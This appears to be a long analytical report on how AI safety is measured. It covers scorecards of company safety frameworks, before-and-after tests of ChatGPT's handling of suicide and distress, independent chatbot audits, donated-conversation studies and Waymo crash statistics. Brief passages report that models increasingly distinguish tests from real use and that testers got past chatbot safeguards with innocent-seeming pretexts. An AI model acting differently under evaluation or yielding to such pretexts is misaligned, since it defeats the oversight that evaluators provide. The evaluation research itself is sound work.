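| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | Disclosure of updates (Abraham and Bucknall) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
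|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 54% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 62% | C |
| Google, including DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 49% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 22% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 41% | F |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | 63% | Not graded |

Cohere has the worst framework of the twelve but the highest percentage for disclosing updates. It is also the company that bans benchmarking outright. A customer who wants to know whether a model will change without warning and a legislator worried about biological weapons should look at different columns.

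The rankings also depend on how each area is weighted. Stelling and colleagues give a quarter of the total to each of four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. Anthropic beats OpenAI by one point because it does much better on governance. If governance counted for less than about a fifth and the other three areas were weighted equally, OpenAI would lead. If governance counted for nothing, G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, would fall from third place to fifth. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's high rank deserves some extra caution.

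Although the rankings at the top are fragile, every framework falls far short of the chosen standard however the four areas are weighted. No company reached 50% in any area, so no weighting would bring a company's total to 50%. Readers can still object to the standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, since other industries took decades to develop their practices.

The scores are also less independent than they seem. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, though its own reviewers assigned the grades. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index. Agreement between these studies may therefore reflect shared assumptions as well as facts about the companies.

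### Careful but silent, talkative but careless

A company might publish little despite employing excellent safety staff, or write a detailed policy and ignore it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish them. The framework's score still depended only on its wording.

A promise may be a poor one even if the company keeps it. Naver, a South Korean technology company, scored 90% on one criterion because it promised to test its models every three months or whenever their performance had increased sixfold. Anthropic had dropped its own three-month deadline in 2024 after finding it counterproductive. Companies score points on this criterion for having a schedule, whether or not the schedule is sensible.

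Wang and colleagues respond to the criticism that scoring rewards talk by arguing that companies that make public promises to a government can reasonably expect the public to ask for proof. Even on the security of model weights, where disclosure can help thieves, every indicator was met by at least one company's public documents, so the other companies could probably disclose more safely.

Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. Writing a firm promise may expose a company to lawsuits, but they regard that exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. They also publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work, and that it has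 to assume official company reports are truthful.

These replies justify trusting a company less when it stays silent, but they don't justify concluding that its product is more dangerous. Abraham and Bucknall make the same distinction, writing that a low score on their scorecard is not evidence of misconduct.

High scores may also become less informative as companies learn the criteria. Once a company knows that naming a risk officer earns points, it can name one without giving that person any power to stop a release.

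### Whether a good framework reduces risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It records that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management is still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues present this as growth in commitments, not as evidence that the frameworks work.

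They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Even if a company follows its framework exactly, a dangerous capability could therefore go undetected before release and never trigger the required safeguards, and none of the document scores would reveal this.

In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, more bluntly calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". This comes from a politician's introduction and is not a finding by the experts. The experts are not entirely separate from the scoring studies, since Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and Ben Bucknall both led chapters. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed the report.

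Stelling and colleagues suggest that researchers next compare documented commitments with actual practice, using model reports, case studies and interviews. Comparing scores with harm would be harder, because there are only about a dozen companies and the highest-scoring ones also have some of the largest numbers of users. Those companies would probably have more incidents just because they have more users, and a company that monitors well and reports honestly would appear to have even more.

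## Before-and-after tests of safety updates

In a before-and-after test, testers put the same questions to a system before and after a change meant to make it safer, then compare the answers. The results are better evidence of how a chatbot answers a person in distress than a score for the company's documents, which doesn't measure the chatbot's answers. ChatGPT's handling of mental distress is a good case to study because OpenAI has published its own results and several outside groups have also run tests.

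### OpenAI's results for its October 2025 update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The update was meant to improve replies to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, are thinking about suicide or self-harm, or depend emotionally on the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal replies, advising on the approach or rating different models' responses.

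Clinicians compared the updated model with its predecessor, GPT-4o, on difficult conversations. Separately, an AI grader scored the updated model and the August 15 version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| | Undesired replies, update compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) | Replies that met OpenAI's standard, August → October (AI grader) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 39% fewer (677 replies) | 27% → 92% |
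| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer (630 replies) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer (507 replies) | 50% → 97% |

OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies fell by 65% to 80% in real traffic.

The "39% fewer" figure is relative, and OpenAI doesn't publish the starting rate. The drop could be from 40 undesired replies in 100 with GPT-4o to about 24 with the update, or from 10 to about 6. OpenAI also doesn't publish clinicians' ratings for the August version, so the only published before-and-after scores for the update itself come from an AI grader and from OpenAI's traffic estimates. The clinicians gave the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time.

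### Who set the test

OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and ran the grader. Clinicians from a network OpenAI had built reviewed the standard, which gives some protection against eccentric criteria. But OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to test it. Training on the guides should raise the model's score whether or not they describe what helps a person in crisis.

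The choice of conversations matters even more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built the tests around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. They retroactively ran the two newest tests, which cover mental health and emotional reliance, on the August version. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Choosing such cases is a sensible way to find room for improvement but a poor way to measure progress, as an example with invented numbers shows.

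Suppose an old model and a new one are tested on the same 1,000 conversations. Each fails 100, including 30 that both fail, so both score 90%. On a test made up of only the 100 conversations that the old model failed, the old model would score 0% and the new one 70%, although neither is safer than the other.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the rise from 27% to 92% came about this way, but the August version passed some of the cases, so the selection was less extreme than in the example. OpenAI's older tests are a useful check because they predate the August version. On those, acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in conversations about suicidal intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% where users sought instructions for self-harm. Failures therefore fell by a little under half, which is a large improvement but much closer to the clinicians' figures than to the 89% fall implied by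 the headline result.

The update may have had small side effects. The rate of made-up answers in a quiz of about 4,000 factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

### An outside test with the opposite result

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-4o and GPT-5. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). The Center concluded that OpenAI was trading safety for engagement.

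MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) dates the Center's statement to October 14, but the tests preceded the October 3 update. The two results don't directly conflict, because GPT-5 may have been worse than GPT-4o in August and better in October.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could in cases where earlier models would simply refuse. OpenAI found that this made answers both safer and more helpful, while the Center argued that it worked less well than refusal. But OpenAI's published comparison tested GPT-5 Thinking against an older reasoning model, o3, so the two sides tested different pairs of models.

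The Center's gap is also small enough to be chance. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the calculation is:

difference = 63/120 − 52/120 = 52.5% − 43.3% = 9.2 points

standard error = √(0.525 × 0.475/120 + 0.433 × 0.567/120) = 6.4 points

95% interval = 9.2 ± 1.96 × 6.4 = about −3 to +22 points

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. The interval includes zero, so the totals alone don't establish that GPT-5 was worse.

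However, the samples weren't independent, because both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are harder than others, and a comparison prompt by prompt removes that source of variation. Only the prompts on which the models differed then matter. Call the number on which only GPT-5 gave a harmful answer *b*, and the number on which only GPT-4o did *c*. The standard error becomes √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/120) ÷ 120. Since 63 − 52 = 11, *b* must exceed *c* by 11, but the totals fit many different pairs:

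| Only GPT-5 harmful (*b*) | Only GPT-4o harmful (*c*) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | +2 to +16 points |
| 35 | 24 | −3 to +22 points |

In the first case, the Center would have fairly good evidence that GPT-5 did worse on these prompts. In the second, pairing would add almost nothing.

Neither interval accounts for how the Center chose and worded its prompts. The Center reported in slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026) that users could easily get past ChatGPT's filters by giving an innocent reason for asking. If so, a slightly different set of prompts could have produced quite different totals.

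The Center also found that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, a difference far too large to be chance. Whether this is a fault depends on the standard. One of OpenAI's published examples of a good reply, to a frightened user with delusions, gives a crisis number and then invites the user to keep talking. That invitation might keep someone safe for the next hour, but it might also stop them from calling anyone.

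Outside tests after the update partly supported OpenAI. In November 2025 Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, reported that ChatGPT and three rivals had become significantly better at handling explicit talk of suicide. It still judged them unsafe across the wider range of mental health conditions that affect young people. OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) describes a test in which psychologists found that the chatbot missed risky behaviour and encouraged delusional beliefs. Such failures are compatible with a score of 92%, which leaves 8 bad replies in every 100 difficult conversations.

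### What happens after the first answer

Many tests score a single reply. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) instead tested longer conversations. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, each beginning with a statement of suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history, which tested whether the chatbot would return to the recommendation.

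The chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of their opening replies, but they responded very differently when the user declined it. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten.

The audit included two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, which makes it a before-and-after test by outsiders. In all five pairs, the newer version gave up sooner on average.

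| Older → newer version | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that asked about the user's safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | 54.7% → 26.0% | 97.4% → 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | 66.0% → 20.7% | 97.0% → 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 99.3% → 89.3% | 2.0% → 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 → 5.5 | 0% → 0% | 97.2% → 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 → 5.5 | 0% → 0% | 90.7% → 100% |

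The large falls were all in OpenAI's models. Both Claude lines started so close to zero that they could hardly fall further. A tester would conclude that the new versions were worse by counting recommendations, but would see little change or a slight improvement by counting questions about safety.

Nepal and colleagues accept that nobody knows how persistently a chatbot should urge someone to seek outside help. Repeating a phone number ten times to someone who has said no may do no good. But only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it, a question central to the suicide-prevention training given to laypeople. The chatbots that stopped urging outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

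We would expect these results if companies had trained their models for the first reply. California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services since January 2026, and a test of single replies would have given all 17 chatbots nearly full marks. Such a test would also pass a chatbot that stops mentioning the crisis line after a hundred messages. But the audit can't show why newer versions persist less, and deliberate changes in clinical advice could also be the cause.

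OpenAI tested long conversations in October 2025 and reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a difficult set. Its published chart covers users who ask for self-harm instructions, but a chatbot can refuse every such request and still stop recommending help.

### One instruction, with and without

Consecutive versions of a model differ in many ways at once. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolated a single safeguard by testing the same chatbots with and without one set of instructions. The instructions told the chatbot that the user was aged 13 to 17 and directed it to put safety first, discourage emotional dependence and encourage support from trusted people and professionals.

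Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 variants. For example, a teenager might accept the suggestion to tell a parent in one variant and decline it in another. An AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and each conversation ran for up to 20 exchanges. An AI judge scored the conversations on 22 criteria.

The instructions reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and every chatbot improved. The average concealed very uneven results:

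- Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, though many of the improved replies only partly met the criterion.
- Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.
- Failures to respond to self-harm stayed close to 75%.

Mock and colleagues suggest that the instructions were better at suppressing behaviour they explicitly discouraged than at helping a chatbot recognise a hint. A company could therefore truthfully announce a large fall in failures even if the most dangerous kind was as common as before.

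When a teenager pushed back against a limit, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the instructions and still rose by 9.9 points with them.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The AI judge agreed with most clinicians on 91% of the judgements used to check it, but most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied at all. On the 58 about the quality of a reply, agreement was only moderate (0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). The comparison between the two conditions is probably more reliable than either rate alone, because the same judge scored both.

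### The app and the developer service

Both of these studies reached the models through the services that companies sell to developers, which don't include all the instructions and filters of the consumer apps. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that difference affects the answers. In March 2026, the researchers asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times through each route, and collected 30,000 answers. Clinicians had already rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be.

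For the six most dangerous questions, the apps answered directly 4.6% of the time and the developer services 24.8%. The answers to individual questions show how much companies differ:

| | Developer service | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 48.2% | 0% |
| Grok | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 5.8% |

Testing only through the developer service would make the Claude app look far more dangerous than it was, but it would make ChatGPT look safer than it was. Microsoft's default filters may be one reason for the ChatGPT error, since Cantor and colleagues used OpenAI's model through Microsoft's service.

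A direct answer is only a rough sign of danger, and a refusal isn't always safe, since it can leave a suicidal person without help. The study also tested only single questions, so it can't show whether the apps' extra protection lasts through a long conversation.

### Testing the app itself

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, instructions and filters for users it knows or suspects to be 13 to 17. The launch gave outsiders an unusual opportunity to compare ChatGPT before and after a safety update. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, had already tested ChatGPT that summer, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts, more than 4,000 of them, on the same kinds of accounts.

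Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others failed and some results got worse. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute thought were warranted. OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

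A safeguard may treat a test account differently from a real one. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent account received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics triggered alerts. Tests on new accounts may therefore understate the protection for established users, though a teenager could easily have a first crisis within a week of opening an account.

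The institute can't be sure that the teen features caused every change it saw, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model in the same weeks. Running the same prompts on adult accounts on the same dates would have helped separate the effects of the teen features from those of any model change. The institute takes money from some of the companies it evaluates, but says it keeps full editorial independence.

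The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT again in late 2026, using four accounts registered to 13-year-olds in different countries. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that 41% of 120 prompts produced harmful answers. This is lower than the earlier 43% and 53%, but the model and the type of account had both changed, so the drop may not reflect a recovery in safety.

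After the researchers tried to get round the safeguards, the share of harmful responses rose to 82%. They retried only the prompts that ChatGPT had first handled safely, so the share could only go up, and they succeeded on about seven in ten of them. This is worrying evidence of what a determined teenager could get from ChatGPT, but it is a poor estimate of what an ordinary teenager would see.

### What a credible test needs

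Someone other than the team that trains the model should set the standard and choose the conversations before seeing any results. That team should not see the conversations. The test should include both ordinary and difficult cases, chosen without regard to which version fails them. It should also include harmless conversations, because otherwise a chatbot that gave a crisis number in reply to every sad remark would get full marks.

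The graders shouldn't know which version wrote a reply, and *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is feasible. Three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations without knowing which model had written the replies. Their agreement was 0.77 on the same scale from chance to perfect, and an AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. An AI grader can then score thousands of conversations, far more than clinicians have time to read. The clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. Bentley and colleagues work for Spring Health, a mental health company that developed the test, so other clinicians should repeat the check.

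A test also needs enough prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the Center's, a test with independent samples would need about 460 prompts for each version, almost four times as many as the Center used. Asking each question many times, as Cantor and colleagues did, shows how much a model's answers vary, but a test that runs thirty questions a hundred times still covers only thirty questions.

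The hardest requirement is access to both versions of the system that people use. Once a company updates its app, outsiders can no longer test the old version. The Youth AI Safety Institute had an earlier result to compare against only because it had tested ChatGPT a few weeks before. OpenAI could go back to its August model at any time. The company is therefore best placed to run a before-and-after test, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. Cantor and colleagues propose that companies give researchers a stable access point to their consumer chatbots. For before-and-after tests, companies would have to keep old versions available there, and researchers would need a way to confirm that the access point served the same system as the app.

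## Measuring harm in real use

Even a perfect before-and-after test measures only what a chatbot writes. To learn whether a safeguard reduced harm, researchers also have to find out what happened to the people who read the answers.

Suppose a company adds a safeguard for users in distress. Hospitals treated 40 of its users for self-harm in the six months before the change and 50 in the six months after. (The numbers are invented.) The safeguard seems to have failed, but if the number of users grew from 10 million to 20 million, the rate fell from 4 per million to 2.5. A count of harms therefore means little without a count of uses. The rate might also have fallen without the safeguard, so researchers need a comparison group. If the rate fell from 4 to 3 among similar users who didn't get the safeguard, then:

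effect of the safeguard = (2.5 − 4) − (3 − 4) = −0.5 per million

The safeguard would explain only a third of the decline. Some of the data should also come from a source the company doesn't control, such as hospital records, because a company that decides which injuries to count can lower the reported total without preventing any injuries.

### Conversations that users donated

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) obtained real conversations without OpenAI's help by paying users to donate them. They recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a website for paid online tasks. Each person exported their complete ChatGPT history, and a program on their own computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555 were about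 health.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, an AI model from Google, scored each reply on how likely it was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be and how good the warnings were, then gave it an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk. About one in five health conversations were high-risk, from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. In one high-risk conversation, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. In another, it gave a pregnant user specific doses of medication without suggesting that she ask a doctor.

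The evidence that the grader was right is fairly weak. One researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in every one, but the researcher knew that the grader had flagged them, and the study reports no check by clinicians. No one measured how many dangerous replies the grader missed.

The grader also rescored 5,657 of the conversations after reading a summary of what the same user had revealed in earlier ones. The high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. For example, advice to do heavy weight training looked harmless until the summary showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine. Tests with invented users can easily miss this problem. However, instructions to look for a user's vulnerabilities may make a grader harsher. The rescoring also assumes that ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations, which its first versions couldn't do.

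Most surprisingly, the high-risk rate rose in all four countries with each successive main model, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe GPT-5.2 as falling back from GPT-5.1 only in India and Nigeria, but their figures for Brazil and Pakistan are also lower. GPT-5.2 served only 30 to 282 conversations in each country, so its rates are the least certain. A rate based on 30 conversations can easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low by chance.

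Newer models may also have received harder questions. People who trust a chatbot more may show it blood test results instead of asking what causes headaches. Conversations about symptoms were high-risk 33% to 40% of the time, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. The rise in the high-risk rate remained after the researchers adjusted for topic and country. It also appeared among the 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, whose high-risk rate rose from 19.0% to 27.8%, so a change in who was asking can't explain all of it. But neither check rules out the possibility that the same people asked harder questions about the same topics a few months later.

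Longer conversations could also raise the measured rate of harm, because each conversation is scored by its worst reply. If each reply independently has a 3% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with five replies has a 14% chance of containing at least one, and a conversation with ten replies has a 26% chance. A newer model that kept people talking for longer would therefore look more dangerous even if each reply was just as safe. The researchers name longer conversations as a possible cause, but they report adjusting only for topic and country. Sending the same questions to every version, as OpenAI does with recent conversations before a release, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

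The researchers conclude only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT was upgraded. This finding applies only to people like those in the sample, who do paid tasks online and were willing to share their histories. Most participants in India and Pakistan were young men.

The study counts uses and has data that OpenAI doesn't control, but it measures risk rather than injury. For example, nobody knows whether the baby caught tuberculosis. The study also has no comparison group of people without ChatGPT, who might have asked a doctor, a search engine or a relative.

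### A company's study of its own chatbot

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, could examine conversations without asking users to export anything. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had opted in, half from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot AI, and the other two were at universities.

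Ash's chatbot can suggest a crisis line, and a separate filter can display a banner with one. To find cases that the filter had missed, the researchers used an AI judge to check each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the filter hadn't.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 |
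| Also caught by the filter | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as showing risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis line from Ash | 3 | 0 |

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those conversations. In their methods section, the researchers define the failure rate as a share of the conversations in which clinicians confirmed a risk, which gives 3 of 80, or 3.75%, ten times the reported rate. That overstates the failure rate of the whole system, because the 80 are the difficult cases that the filter had missed. Adding the 456 that the filter caught, and assuming that it was right about all of them, gives 3 of 536, or 0.56%.

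The psychologists also never saw the other 19,200 conversations. If one in 1,000 of those contained a failure, the total would rise by 19. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their rate a lower bound. The drop from three failures to none doesn't show that Ash improved, because the threshold for review changed. In September, one flag from the judge's four readings sent a conversation for review, but in December it took three.

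The researchers' financial interest is a reason to look closely at each choice they made, though it doesn't make their counts false. They chose the most flattering of the three denominators above, and they describe the three failures as "edge cases". They also report that Ash answered questions about suicide directly much less often than OpenAI's models did. Ash directly answered only 5% of the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, compared with 100% for the GPT-5 models. A person who asks a harmless factual question may not consider this safer. Outsiders can't recheck the conversations, because Slingshot AI keeps them private to protect its users.

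The study still contains evidence that an outsider could hardly have produced. One user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, in which red meant "about to do it". The filter missed the code, but Ash understood it and gave the user a crisis line. A tester writing artificial prompts probably wouldn't think of such a code. As with the donated histories, though, the researchers measured what the chatbot did, not whether fewer people hurt themselves.

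### Waymo and the human benchmark

Waymo's driving software is the best-measured AI system in public use. Through June 2026, its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes over the same distance. The count includes every such crash, regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt.

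Waymo builds the benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police crash records and official estimates of miles driven from the counties where its taxis operate.
2. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
3. It raises the number of injury crashes, because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

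Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be 0.68 × 3.77 = 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes, instead of 82%. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, checked the record by lowering Waymo's crash count instead of raising the human count. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

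| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Human drivers compared | Same counties, weighted by where Waymo drives | Same urban areas, unweighted |
| Fewer injury crashes | 82% | 81% |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer injury crashes | 35% fewer crashes of any reportable kind |

The close agreement on injury crashes is good evidence, even though Teoh and colleagues had only 14 of them. The San Francisco figures differ partly because they cover different crashes and use different comparison areas. The institute's area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars did not drive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports that Waymo had 4% more crashes than human drivers in Austin, but the sample was small.

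The pattern of crashes makes the result more believable, because a better driver should improve most on the crashes a driver can prevent. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

Empty cars explain part of the fall in injuries. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from several driverless car companies. In one comparison, 28% of the driverless cars' crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. When the driverless cars had people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

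Jang's figures measure how often a crash injures somebody, not how often cars crash, but they allow a rough check on Waymo's rate. If all the cars had been occupied and had caused injuries at the higher rate, Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.05 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to crashes may be a real benefit, unless empty taxis add enough traffic to cancel it out.

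Fatal crashes are too rare for the institute's data to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. Human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would also have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

All this compares a whole driving system with human drivers, so it doesn't show which software update or safeguard made the difference. Having fewer crashes than an average that includes drunk drivers doesn't by itself make a car safe.

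### Why chatbots have no crash reports

Outsiders can check Waymo's claims largely because American law makes companies report crashes. Under an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a company must report a driverless car's crash within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies have until the following month to report less serious crashes. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the duty begins when the company hears of a crash from any source, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. The agency compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints.

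The system still depends on the companies in two ways. They write the descriptions of their own crashes, and wording can influence how readers assign blame. Judging by physical contact, the automated car hit the other vehicle in 26 of the crashes in Jang's data, but an AI model reading the companies' descriptions identified only 7 of them. Companies also don't have to report how many miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes enough to calculate a crash rate. In 2026, NHTSA declined to require mileage, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticises the revised order for not meaningfully addressing underreporting.

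Insurance claims are another source of data, because someone whose car is damaged by a taxi has a reason to claim whether or not the taxi company records the crash. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles and also found large reductions in claims.

Chatbots have nothing similar. A crash happens at a known time and place, usually in front of witnesses, and leaves physical damage. Bad medical advice may cause harm weeks later, and the doctor who treats the patient may never learn that a chatbot was involved. A mile is a reasonable unit of driving, but a conversation may be one question about vitamins or two hundred messages about suicide. Waymo can be compared with local drivers, but chatbot users have no obvious comparison group, because people who confide in a chatbot may differ greatly from those who don't.

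Some of these gaps could be filled. Medicines, like chatbots, can cause harms that appear late and at home, and the law requires monitoring of medicines after approval. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that health advice from chatbots has no such system. They suggest that donated conversations could be the start of one, since researchers can collect them without the chatbot company's permission.

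### YouTube's recommendations and Epic's sepsis alerts

Two older cases show how far a company's own figure can differ from an outsider's. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting false miracle cures. That December it reported that the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average. YouTube didn't publish the list of videos, so outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation.

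For *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) collected about 8 million recommendations over 15 months, using software that followed the suggestions beside videos from more than 1,000 popular information channels. Recommendations of conspiracy videos fell sharply until May 2019 and then partly recovered, ending about 40% below their level when YouTube announced the change. This figure and YouTube's own could both be right, because YouTube measured what people watched, while the researchers counted what it recommended to a viewer without an account. Together, the two independent measurements are decent evidence that the system's behaviour changed, but neither shows that fewer people came to believe a conspiracy theory or refused a vaccine.

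Researchers have since recorded what people watch. In *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used browsing data that 1,181 Americans shared in 2020. Recommendations rarely led people to extremist channels unless they already followed similar ones. The 2019 change may be one reason, but the study has no data from before it.

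Epic, which makes patient record software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic measured accuracy as the chance that the model would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would get 50%, and Epic reported 76% to 83%. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 63% for 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Epic replied that hospitals need to adjust the model before using it. In 2022, Epic released a new version with a different definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients.

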